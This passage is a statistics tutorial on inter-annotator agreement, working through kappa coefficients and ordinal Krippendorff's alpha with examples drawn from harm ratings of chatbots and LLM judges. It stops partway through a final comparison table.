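# Ordinal Krippendorff's Alpha and Rank Distances for Comparing Annotators and Model Rankings

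## Labels, ratings and rankings, and what it means to agree

An agreement measure is a single number that shows how closely several people or AI systems agree when they label, rate or rank the same things. AI evaluators need these measures because much of what they want to know about a model, such as whether its answers are harmful, depends on someone's judgement, and another person may judge differently. Krippendorff's alpha is a common choice for graded ratings, while Spearman's footrule, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are the usual choices for rankings.

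Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of four chatbots gives the least harmful answers. Three annotators rate each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The evaluator then averages each chatbot's ratings and ranks the chatbots from the lowest average to the highest. Here are invented ratings for one answer from each chatbot.

| | Chatbot W | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y | Chatbot Z |
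|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Annotator B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Annotator C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 4.33 |

Annotators can agree on the ratings they give or on the order in which they put the chatbots, and the table shows that these are different kinds of agreement. B is always one point harsher than A, so they never give the same rating, but they put the chatbots in the same order. A and C give the same rating to two of the four answers but disagree about which chatbot is the least harmful.

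In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 mental-health responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising on examples, but their average ratings still differed, at 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. On severity of potential harm, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.001, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that the ratings are unrelated to the items. On the scale for how clearly a response stated the limits of what an AI can do, one psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 and a colleague gave 163 of those a 2, so the average for those 163 was 3, a rating neither had given them.

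### Items, annotators and scales

An item is one thing that somebody labels, rates or ranks. An annotator is the person or AI model that does this, and evaluators call a large language model in this role an LLM judge. A rating places an item on a fixed scale, so any number of items can share a rating. A ranking places items relative to one another. In the chatbot case, the annotators rate answers but the evaluator ranks chatbots, so the items are different. There may be thousands of answers and only four chatbots, so a figure for agreement on the answers may not apply to the chatbots.

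The distance between two labels depends on the kind of scale. The standard classification, from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), sorts scales by how freely the numbers can be changed without losing the information they record.

On a nominal scale, numbers only name categories, so they can be changed freely as long as different categories keep different numbers. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sorted test prompts into illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. No category lies between the other two, so any two different labels differ equally.

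On an ordinal scale, the order of the values matters but the spacing between them is unknown. The same study had annotators rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, where 2 meant "minor, negligible impact" and 4 meant significant harm with long-lasting consequences. A response rated 4 is worse than one rated 3, but the wording doesn't specify how much worse. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 would record the same judgements as 1 to 5.

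On an interval scale, the differences between values are also meaningful. In degrees Celsius, for example, the difference between 1 and 2 equals the difference between 4 and 5. In AI evaluation, analysts usually assume that a rating scale has this property. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) had three annotators rate 150 responses for harm from 1 to 5 and computed alpha "at interval level", which treats the five ratings as evenly spaced.

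Averaging ratings also relies on this assumption, which can decide a ranking. Say one chatbot gets ratings of 3 and 3, and another gets 1 and 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks more harmful. With the spacing 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, the averages become 3 and 3.5, and the order flips, although the annotators' judgments are the same. Stevens wrote that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal. He also admitted that averaging often leads to fruitful results, and saw no good purpose in outlawing it. Nearly half a century later, Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that statistical software was using his scale types to guide the choice of analysis without regard for the old criticisms of them. So the scale type is probably better treated as a claim about the data that an evaluator should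 be ready to defend than as a rule about which calculations are allowed. Ford and colleagues avoided the issue by comparing their eight models using a statistical model for ordered categories, fitted to 82,256 ratings, which also allowed for some annotators being harsher than others.

### Percent agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. But it also counts matches that happen by chance. With two equally likely labels, annotators who ignore the items and pick at random will match on half of them on average, and with three, on a third.

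Lopsided labels make this much worse. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives the example of a label that covers 95 per cent of the items. Suppose there are 400 chatbot answers and each annotator picks 20 at random to call harmful. The table shows the counts to expect on average.

| | B: harmless | B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmless | 361 | 19 | 380 |
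| A: harmful | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

The two annotators agree on 362 answers (90.5 per cent), nearly all of which they both labelled harmless. They agree on only one of the 39 answers that at least one of them labelled harmful, so the labels are little help in finding harmful answers.

Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved:

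coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest value that difference can take. Perfect agreement therefore gives a coefficient of 1. In the table above, observed and expected agreement are both 0.905, so the coefficient is 0. It is negative when annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

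Chance-corrected agreement depends on how we define chance. If a lenient annotator flags 10 of 100 answers as harmful and a strict one flags 50, including those 10, they agree on 60 answers, so observed agreement is 0.6.

Scott's pi, from 1955, calculates chance agreement by pooling both annotators' labels. Here 60 of the 200 labels, or 0.3, are "harmful". Expected agreement is therefore 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and pi is (0.60 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.05.

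Cohen's kappa, from 1960, gives each annotator a separate pool. (Writers also use "kappa" loosely for the whole family of such coefficients.) The lenient annotator says "harmful" with probability 0.1 and the strict one with probability 0.5, so expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.20. Kappa comes out higher because the calculation attributes part of the gap between the two annotators to chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard this as a serious fault, since a systematic difference between annotators is evidence that the data are unreliable. They were arguing for Krippendorff's own coefficient, but the point seems right for anyone who will use different annotators next time. Artstein and Poesio hold that pi concerns chance agreement among arbitrary annotators, while kappa concerns the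 particular annotators who produced the data, and that the choice should depend on which of these one wants to know about. The choice matters little when annotators use the labels at similar rates. In one of their examples, with 70 per cent agreement, pi is 0.341 and kappa is 0.348.

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more annotators. It calculates the share of annotator pairs who match on each item, then averages these shares over all items. If three annotators split two to one, for example, the item scores one third. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, as Scott's pi does, so it generalises pi despite its name. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for a good deal of later confusion.

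Lopsided labels are common in safety work, and they can make raw agreement much higher than chance-corrected agreement. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges answer yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses in English and in five translations, and checked whether each judge gave the same labels across the languages. One question was whether the chatbot had refused a request for advice in a regulated field such as finance. Command-A's labels for this question matched 99.89 per cent of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. GPT-4o-Mini's labels matched 100 per cent of the time, and its alpha was undefined because the formula divides by expected disagreement, which is zero when every label is the same.

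That part of the data contained hardly any refusals, so the labels are poor evidence of whether Command-A can recognise one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has a milder version of the problem. In four of the studies it re-annotated, fewer than 14 per cent of the labels were positive, and human annotators agreed on over 85 per cent of texts while alpha stayed below 0.45. With only 100 texts per study, relabelling a single text could change alpha a lot.

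Agreement coefficients can differ widely on the same data because they model chance differently. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged, among other things, whether points made by human peer reviewers had enough evidence behind them. On 353 of these yes-or-no labels, they agreed 83.9 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, while Gwet's AC1, which assumes little chance agreement when one label dominates, was 0.81. On the usual verbal scale, these values mean "slight" and "almost perfect" agreement. An evaluator with lopsided labels should therefore report the raw percentage agreement and the count of each label beside any chance-corrected figure, and ideally collect more examples of the rare label.

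### Reliability, validity and association

Evaluators compute these coefficients to assess reliability, the extent to which independent annotators following the same instructions would reproduce the data. Hayes and Krippendorff say that the annotators must work separately, that the items should be roughly a random sample of those at issue, and that the annotators should be of a kind found elsewhere. The last condition is easy to miss. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the three annotators were authors on the paper and presumably shared much understanding that isn't in the written instructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how strangers would apply those instructions.

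Labels are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Unreliable labels cast doubt on validity, because when annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. Reliable labels can still be invalid since, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Strict agreement means giving the same values. Association means that the values rise and fall together, which for rankings means having the same order. Annotators A and B in the first table show perfect association but no exact agreement. B's extra point is harmless if the evaluator only wants to order the four chatbots and B rates all of them. But an evaluator who wants to block every answer rated 4 or higher would block one answer using A's ratings and two using B's.

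Researchers can easily report association and then write as if they had shown agreement. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings with the averaged ratings of six graduate students. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was between 0.91 and 0.95, and the paper takes this to confirm that GPT-4o's ratings "accurately reflect the actual harmfulness" of the responses. But the correlation would be the same if GPT-4o had rated every response one point lower. Even perfect agreement with the students would not show that GPT-4o's ratings were accurate, because the students could be wrong.

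Offsets of that size occur in practice. *StereoTales* (2026) compared ratings from 23 LLM judges with human ratings of how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations are. Judges from Google's Gemini and Gemma families rated harm systematically lower than people did, by up to about a point for some attributes, while several OpenAI models gave ratings close to the human ones or slightly above them. Readers can learn of both the gaps and the correlations only because the study reports them separately.

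The rank measures come from the study of association. The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced rank correlation in 1904 and the footrule in 1906, and the British statistician Maurice Kendall added tau in 1938. Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha from 1970 onwards for content analysis, the systematic classification of material such as newspaper articles and speeches. Researchers in that field had to show that other readers would have coded the same texts in the same way. In one example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's prospects from 0, a sure loser, to 3, a likely winner, but not everyone rated every article. Alpha can handle missing ratings, any number of annotators and ordered categories because it is calculated from the size of the disagreements instead of a count of exact matches.

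## How ordinal Krippendorff's alpha is computed

Krippendorff's alpha compares two averages. Observed disagreement is the average difference between values that annotators gave to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between values drawn at random from all the values they gave. Then

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

As with the earlier coefficients, perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Alpha is negative when ratings of the same answer differ more than ratings picked at random, either by chance in a small sample or because annotators disagree systematically.

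For labels without an order, this formula is equivalent to the chance-corrected formula from the previous section, because every mismatch counts as a difference of 1 and disagreement is therefore one minus agreement. Defining alpha in terms of disagreement lets some mismatches count more than others. Nominal, ordinal and interval alpha use the same formula and the same counts, and differ only in how they measure the size of a difference.

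*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four annotators, 12 items and five categories. The values could be, for example, harm ratings of 12 chatbot answers.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Annotator B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
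| Annotator C | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |
| Annotator D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |

Seven of the 48 cells are empty, which leaves 41 values. The annotators disagree on only three items: 2, 6 and 8.

### The coincidence matrix

The first step is to count pairs of values within each item. An item with m values has m(m − 1) pairs, counting each pair in both orders. Krippendorff weights each pair by 1/(m − 1), so the item adds m to the total. Without the weights, an item with four values would contribute 12 pairs and an item with two values only 2, giving the first item six times the influence for twice as many ratings.

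Item 1 has three 1s, which make six matching pairs with a weight of 1/2 each, so it adds 3 to the cell for 1 and 1. Item 2 has three 2s and a 3, which make 12 pairs with a weight of 1/3 each. Six of them match, which adds 2 to the cell for 2 and 2. The other six add 1 to the cell for 2 and 3 and 1 to the cell for 3 and 2. Item 6 has four different values, so it adds 1/3 to each of 12 cells off the diagonal.

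Item 12 has a single value, a 3 from annotator B. It has no partner, so it makes no pairs and drops out of the calculation altogether, including the pool for expected disagreement. That leaves 40 pairable values. Adding up the contributions of the other 11 items gives the coincidence matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 10 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 13 |
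| 3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 |

The diagonal holds the matches, 32 out of 40. The totals show how often the annotators used each category. The matrix doesn't record who gave which value, so the annotators are interchangeable, as they are in Scott's pi.

This way of counting lets alpha handle missing ratings and can change its value considerably. Ordinal alpha here is 0.815 with every pairable value included, but 0.685 with only the eight items that all four annotators rated. Everyone agreed on the incomplete items 1, 10 and 11, which are at the two ends of the scale, so discarding them removes evidence that the annotators can tell the extremes apart.

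The missing ratings have to be unrelated to item difficulty, though. If annotators skip the answers they find hard to judge, those answers get few ratings or none, and alpha mostly measures agreement on the easy ones.

### The ordinal difference between two categories

The next step is to decide how far apart two categories are. For ordinal data, Krippendorff counts the values from category c to category k inclusive, subtracts half the values in c and k themselves, and squares the result. Writing n_c for the number of values in category c, and likewise for the others:

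squared difference = (n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2)²

The example has nine 1s and thirteen 2s, so the difference between 1 and 2 is 22 − 22/2 = 11 before squaring and 121 after. From 1 to 4 there are 9 + 13 + 10 + 5 = 37 values, and subtracting half of 9 + 5 gives 30, or 900 when squared. Here are all the differences before squaring.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 22.5 | 30 | 34 |
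| 2 | | 11.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 | | | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | | | | 4 |

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference over the coincidence matrix. Matches contribute nothing, and each kind of mismatch appears twice, once above the diagonal and once below, so

observed disagreement = (2/40) × (4/3 × 11² + 1/3 × 22.5² + 1/3 × 30² + 4/3 × 11.5² + 1/3 × 19² + 1/3 × 7.5²) = 47.3

For expected disagreement, imagine writing the 40 values on slips of paper and drawing two without putting the first one back. The chance of drawing a 1 and then a 2 is 9/40 × 13/39. Doing this for all ten pairs of categories gives

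expected disagreement = (2 / (40 × 39)) × (9 × 13 × 11² + 9 × 10 × 22.5² + … + 5 × 3 × 4²) = 256.1

Ordinal alpha is therefore 1 − 47.3/256.1 = 0.815.

Krippendorff also computed alpha on the same data with other difference functions. For nominal data, the squared difference is 1 for any mismatch. For interval data, it is (c − k)², where c and k are the two values. For ratio data, which have a true zero, as lengths do, it is ((c − k)/(c + k))². Dividing by the sum makes 1 and 2 further apart than 4 and 5.

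| Scale | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.200 | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Ratio | 0.022 | 0.111 | 0.797 |
| Ordinal | 47.3 | 256.1 | 0.815 |
| Interval | 0.433 | 2.872 | 0.849 |

The disagreements are measured in different units on each scale, so only the ratios are comparable. Nominal alpha is the lowest because it treats all disagreements as equally large, even though the one differing rating on items 2 and 8 was only one category away from the others.

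Item 6, on which the annotators gave 1, 2, 3 and 4, accounts for half of the observed disagreement on the nominal scale, 73 per cent on the ordinal scale and 77 per cent on the interval scale. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, recomputed nominal alpha without this item and got 0.86. Ordinal alpha without it is 0.94. A single item can change alpha a lot in a sample this small, which is one reason to report a confidence interval.

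### Ordinal alpha as a calculation on ranks

The ordinal difference function has a simple meaning in terms of ranks. We sort the 40 values from lowest to highest, number the positions from 1 to 40, and give equal values the average of the positions they occupy.

| Category | Count | Positions | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1–9 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 10–22 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 23–32 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 33–37 | 35 |
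| 5 | 3 | 38–40 | 39 |

The average ranks of 1 and 2 are 11 apart, and those of 1 and 4 are 30 apart, as in the table of differences.

Before squaring, Krippendorff's ordinal distance between two categories always equals the difference between their average ranks. If category c is below category k, with n_c values in c, n_k values in k, S values below c and B values strictly between them, then the average rank of c is S + (n_c + 1)/2 and the average rank of k is S + n_c + B + (n_k + 1)/2. The difference is B + (n_c + n_k)/2. Krippendorff's formula takes the number of values from c to k, which is n_c + B + n_k, and subtracts half of n_c + n_k, which also gives B + (n_c + n_k)/2.

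Ordinal alpha is therefore interval alpha computed on pooled average ranks. If an evaluator's software offers only interval alpha, they can get the ordinal version by removing items with only one rating, replacing each remaining rating with its average rank in the pool, and computing interval alpha on the ranks.

The rank reading also makes the result easier to interpret. Hughes shows that under a standard statistical model, in which each rating is the item's true level plus random error, interval alpha is the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items. Applied to ranks, an ordinal alpha of 0.815 means that the variance among ratings of the same item is about 18 per cent of the variance among all the ratings. (Spearman's rho is also a correlation of ranks, but it ranks each annotator's values separately.)

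Only the order of the values affects their ranks, so renumbering the categories in the same order does not change ordinal alpha. If the categories in the example are numbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 instead of 1 to 5, as in the previous section, ordinal alpha stays at 0.815. Interval alpha rises from 0.849 to 0.916, even though the annotators' ordinal judgements are the same.

Unused categories don't affect ordinal alpha either. Krippendorff adds an unused rank to the example between the 4s and the 5s, so that the old 5s become 6s. The average ranks of the other categories stay the same because the new one is empty. Interval alpha would rise to 0.885, because the top ratings are now further from the rest. If annotators never pick 3 on a five-point harm scale, ordinal alpha is the same as it would be on a four-point scale without that category.

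### Distances that depend on how annotators used the scale

A drawback of the rank reading is that categories annotators use often are far apart and categories they rarely use are close together. This is because the distance between two neighbouring categories is half the number of values in them. In the example, the squared distance is 121 between 1 and 2 but only 16 between 4 and 5, and categories 2 and 3 are as far apart as 3 and 5.

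The usual defence of basing distances on category frequencies is that an ordinal scale provides no other information about spacing. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, used ordinal alpha to measure agreement between two AI coders who rated 451 prediction-market contracts and real-world events on three-point scales. Adegbenro derives the coefficient in the appendix and argues that it suits an ordinal scale because any increasing set of labels gives the same result. The relative size of two disagreements depends on "how the scale is used in the data" rather than on an assumption that the steps are equal.

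A more intuitive argument for this distance is that it also reflects how many places an answer moves in the overall order. If annotators put most answers in categories 1 and 2, moving an answer from 1 to 2 takes it past many others, while moving it from 4 to 5 takes it past very few. Counting places in this way is reasonable for an evaluator who mainly wants to order the answers.

Setting distances by category frequency is less reasonable when the rare categories are the important ones, as they often are in safety work. Suppose annotators give 1,000 harm ratings, with 700 ratings of 1, 150 of 2, 80 of 3, 40 of 4 and 30 of 5. The distance between 1 and 2 is 425 places, while the distance between 2 and 5 is only 210. After squaring, a disagreement over whether an answer is harmless (1) or slightly harmful (2) counts about four times as much as one over whether it is slightly harmful (2) or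 extremely harmful (5). I doubt many people designing a harm scale would choose those weights.

Adegbenro points out that a disagreement between the lowest and highest of three categories always counts at least as much as one between the lowest and the middle. The same holds whenever the span of one disagreement contains the span of another. But the span from 2 to 5 does not contain the span from 1 to 2, so a disagreement between 2 and 5 does not necessarily count more than one between 1 and 2.

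The distances can also change when nobody changes their ratings of the existing items. Suppose the four annotators in the 12-item example rate ten more answers and give them all a 5. There are now 43 values in category 5, and the distance between 4 and 5 rises from 4 to 24, while the distance between 1 and 2 stays at 11. A disagreement between 4 and 5 now counts for much more than one between 1 and 2, instead of much less. Ordinal alphas from different sets of answers can therefore give different weights to the same disagreement. To test whether new instructions have improved agreement, it is safer to have annotators rate the same answers under both the old and new instructions, and to report how often they used each category.

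The effect is strong when nearly all the ratings are at one end of the scale. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, had three people rate 209 recordings of voice-agent conversations on eight five-point scales, to see whether an AI judge could stand in for them. On the scale for handling accents, the average human rating was 4.88, and alpha for the three people was 0.04. For the average to be that high, at least 87 per cent of the ratings must have been 5s. By Krippendorff's formula, the distance between 4 and 5 was therefore more than three quarters of the distance between 1 and 5, so a one-point difference counted as a serious disagreement.

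Across the eight scales, alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.08. Sayyad and colleagues caution that a value near zero on a scale like this reflects the distribution of the ratings "rather than genuine rater disagreement". That seems right for the accent scale, where the raters had little variation to agree about. I find it less convincing for clarity of speech, where alpha was −0.15. Two of the raters averaged 3.74 and 4.85 on that scale, which looks like genuine disagreement about how to use it.

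### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, is the main alternative for ordered categories. It extends Cohen's kappa by giving each kind of mismatch a weight that the analyst fixes in advance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement comes from multiplying the two annotators' separate rates of using each category, as in ordinary kappa. On a scale with q categories, the linear weight for a disagreement between categories i and j is |i − j|/(q − 1), and the quadratic weight is the square of that. On a five-point scale, a one-step disagreement has a linear weight of 1/4 and a quadratic weight of 1/16, while a disagreement between 1 and 5 has a weight of 1 in both cases. Quadratic weights therefore penalize near misses much less.

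Rapallo (2020), in *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves*, observes that the main arguments for both linear and quadratic weights are theoretical. With quadratic weights, weighted kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation. With linear weights, it is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas from splitting the scale in two at each possible point, for example into "1" and "2 or more", then into "2 or less" and "3 or more". Linear weights also add up like physical distances, so the distance from 1 to 3 is the distance from 1 to 2 plus the distance from 2 to 3. Under quadratic weights, the distance from 1 to 3 is four times the distance from 1 to 2, rather than twice.

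The choice makes a real difference to the result. *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2019) includes a table in which two raters sort 100 cases into three categories.

| | Second rater: 1 | Second rater: 2 | Second rater: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| First rater: 2 | 0 | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| First rater: 3 | 0 | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 13 | 24 | 63 | 100 |

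They agree on 89 cases, and all 11 disagreements are between categories 2 and 3. Unweighted kappa is 0.796, linear kappa is 0.843 and quadratic kappa is 0.892. Ordinal alpha is 0.834.

Ordinal alpha is well below quadratic kappa here because of which categories the raters disagreed on. Together, the raters used category 1 for 26 ratings, category 2 for 51 and category 3 for 123. These counts make the ordinal distance between 2 and 3 more than twice the distance between 1 and 2, whereas quadratic weights make the two steps equal. If the same 11 disagreements had been between the two rarer categories, they would have lowered ordinal alpha less.

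How each coefficient handles chance has almost no effect on this table. With quadratic weights, Gwet gets 0.8922 for kappa and 0.8926 for alpha. Alpha with quadratic weights is the same as interval alpha, because dividing every difference by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. The distances therefore account for almost all of the gap between 0.892 and 0.834.

Cohen's kappa only works for two annotators who rated the same items. Anthony Conger's generalisation averages observed and chance agreement over all pairs of annotators. On Krippendorff's example with quadratic weights, Gwet reports 0.858 for Conger's kappa, 0.865 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.849 for alpha. Part of the difference comes from the missing ratings. In Gwet's software, every item counts equally towards observed agreement in the two kappas, however many people rated it, while items with more ratings count more in alpha.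 All the disagreement in the example is on items with four ratings, so it counts more in alpha.

Neither kappa nor alpha can reach 1 when two annotators use the categories at different rates, because they must then disagree on some items. Rapallo shows that the arrangement of ratings that gives the highest kappa for given rates also depends on the weights. Some analysts divide kappa by the highest value it can reach at those rates, but this hides a systematic difference between the annotators that an evaluator should want to know about.

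Fixed weights are preferable when an evaluator can say how bad each kind of disagreement is, or needs to compare results across datasets. They assume a spacing between categories, but the assumption is explicit, so anyone can dispute it. The weights need not be linear or quadratic. If mistaking a severe harm for a minor one is ten times as bad as mistaking a minor harm for none, the evaluator can set the weights in that ratio. Ordinal alpha suits an evaluator who has no view about spacing and accepts spacing derived from the data.

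Alpha can also use linear weights, by taking absolute differences instead of squared ones. On Krippendorff's example, this would lower interval alpha from 0.849 to 0.800. Hughes calls the practice disastrous because it produces estimates that are much too low. This is a strong objection when alpha is meant to estimate an intraclass correlation, but when alpha is only a summary of disagreement, it mainly shows that values from linear and squared differences are not comparable.

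### Why two programs can report different ordinal alphas

Software that offers an "ordinal" alpha does not always compute the one Krippendorff defined. The R function kripp.alpha uses his definition. An online worked example, *Krippendorff's Alpha*, runs it on the 12-item data and gets 0.743 for nominal alpha and 0.815 for ordinal alpha.

The R package krippendorffsalpha also has an "ordinal" setting, but by default it uses the squared difference between the numbers, which is the interval rule. In the package's manual, *Measuring Agreement Using Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Hughes (2022) warns that this "may be inappropriate" for ordinal data and tells users to supply their own distance function if so. The earlier paper on the package lists the same rule for ordinal data and describes adjacent ranks as equidistant. On the 12-item data, this default gives an alpha of about 0.85.

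That package also seems to treat single values differently. Hughes reports a nominal alpha of 0.7429 for the full example and 0.8571 without item 6, where Krippendorff's method gives 0.7434 and 0.8574. The package probably includes annotator B's lone 3 when it computes expected disagreement, since doing so reproduces both of its figures. The effect is tiny here but would be larger in a dataset where many items had only one rating, especially if those ratings were unusual.

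Gwet's R package, irrCAC, uses another version of alpha. Its "ordinal" weights depend on the number of steps between two categories, not on how often annotators used them. Disagreements of one, two, three and four steps count in the proportions 1, 3, 6 and 10, so the weights fall between linear and quadratic. Alpha with these weights is 0.834 on the 12-item data. The Python language toolkit NLTK treats any two different labels as completely different unless the user supplies a distance function, so it computes nominal alpha by default, even for ratings from 1 to 5.

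| Rule for the size of a disagreement | Alpha on the 12-item example |
|---|---|
| Any mismatch counts the same (NLTK's default) | 0.743 |
| Krippendorff's ordinal difference (kripp.alpha) | 0.815 |
| Ordinal weights in irrCAC | 0.834 |
| Squared difference between the numbers (krippendorffsalpha's default) | about 0.85 |

Papers also sometimes conflate these rules. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently LLM judges repeat their own ratings, gives Krippendorff's frequency formula but adds that it "usually reduces to" the squared difference in rank position. If rank position means a category's position on the scale, this is true only in special cases. When annotators use every category equally often, neighbouring categories are all the same distance apart, so ordinal alpha equals interval alpha on evenly spaced numbers. With only two categories there is a single distance, so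 nominal, ordinal and interval alpha are equal.

One of the datasets in *Rating Roulette* has three labels: the first model is better, the two are tied, or the second model is better. For these labels, the shortcut is exact if annotators prefer each model equally often, however rare ties are, because a tie is then halfway between the other two labels. It fails when one model usually wins. *Rating Roulette* also uses five-point quality ratings, which are rarely spread evenly enough for the shortcut to hold.

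Readers can only tell which ordinal alpha a paper used if it specifies the difference function. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports an ordinal alpha of 0.91 for five AI judges on a 0-to-10 scale and gives the frequency-based formula. If a paper omits the formula but names the program, running that program on the 12-item example will usually show which difference function it uses.

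## How ordinal alpha differs from nominal measures

Alpha can change a great deal when an analyst treats graded ratings as unordered labels. In the newspaper example from Hayes and Krippendorff, the five annotators gave 159 ratings to the 40 articles, from sure loser (0) through somewhat competitive (1) and competitive (2) to likely winner (3). These ratings give four different alphas, depending on which measurement scale the analyst assumes.

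| Scale | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.4765 |
| Ordinal | 0.7598 |
| Interval | 0.7574 |
| Ratio | 0.6621 |

### Why ordinal alpha is higher here

The annotators disagreed often but rarely by much. They were unanimous on 15 articles, differed by at most one step on another 22, and differed by as much as two steps on only three. No article got both a 0 and a 3. The next table groups the mismatches in the coincidence matrix by size and compares their counts with those expected if the 159 ratings were paired at random.

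| Size of mismatch | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 56.3 | 68.8 |
| Two steps | 3.0 | 37.7 |
| Three steps | 0 | 6.9 |
| All mismatches | 59.3 | 113.3 |

Nominal alpha depends only on the last row. The annotators mismatched about half as often as expected by chance, so nominal alpha is 1 − 59.3/113.3, or 0.48. But one-step mismatches were only 18 per cent rarer than expected by chance, while two-step mismatches were 92 per cent rarer. The annotators distinguished distant categories well but neighbouring ones poorly, and only the ordered versions of alpha give more weight to distant mismatches.

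A short formula connects the two coefficients:

1 − ordinal alpha = (1 − nominal alpha) × (average size of observed mismatches / average size of chance mismatches)

"Size" means the squared difference on the chosen scale. The formula holds because disagreement is the share of pairs that mismatch multiplied by the average size of a mismatch. It also works for interval alpha, where the arithmetic is easier to follow. Mismatches of one, two and three steps have sizes 1, 4 and 9, so the observed mismatches average 1.15 and the chance mismatches 2.48, a ratio of 0.463. Multiplying this ratio by 1 − 0.4765 gives 0.243, so interval alpha is 1 − 0.243 = 0.757.

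Hayes and Krippendorff observe that alpha is always higher than its nominal version when the disagreements "conform to the metric" the analyst chose. More precisely, the formula makes ordinal alpha higher than nominal alpha when the annotators' mismatches are smaller on average than chance mismatches, and lower when they are larger.

Ordinal and interval alpha are nearly equal here because the way the annotators used the categories puts neighbouring ones 45, 52 and 34.5 ranks apart, which is close to even spacing. Ratio alpha is lower because "sure loser" is numbered 0, and on a ratio scale any difference from zero counts as the largest possible. Confusing a sure loser with a somewhat competitive candidate is therefore as bad as confusing one with a likely winner. Mismatches between 0 and 1 make up 77 per cent of the observed disagreement on this scale. But "sure loser" is only the lowest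 category, not a true zero, and numbering the categories 1 to 4 would give a ratio alpha of 0.748.

### When ordinal alpha is lower, or the same

Suppose two annotators rate ten answers as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) in harm. They agree on eight answers, rating two low, four medium and two high. Ordinal alpha then depends on how they rate the other two.

| Ratings of the two disputed answers | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha |
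|---|---|---|
| Low and medium; medium and high | 0.70 | 0.81 |
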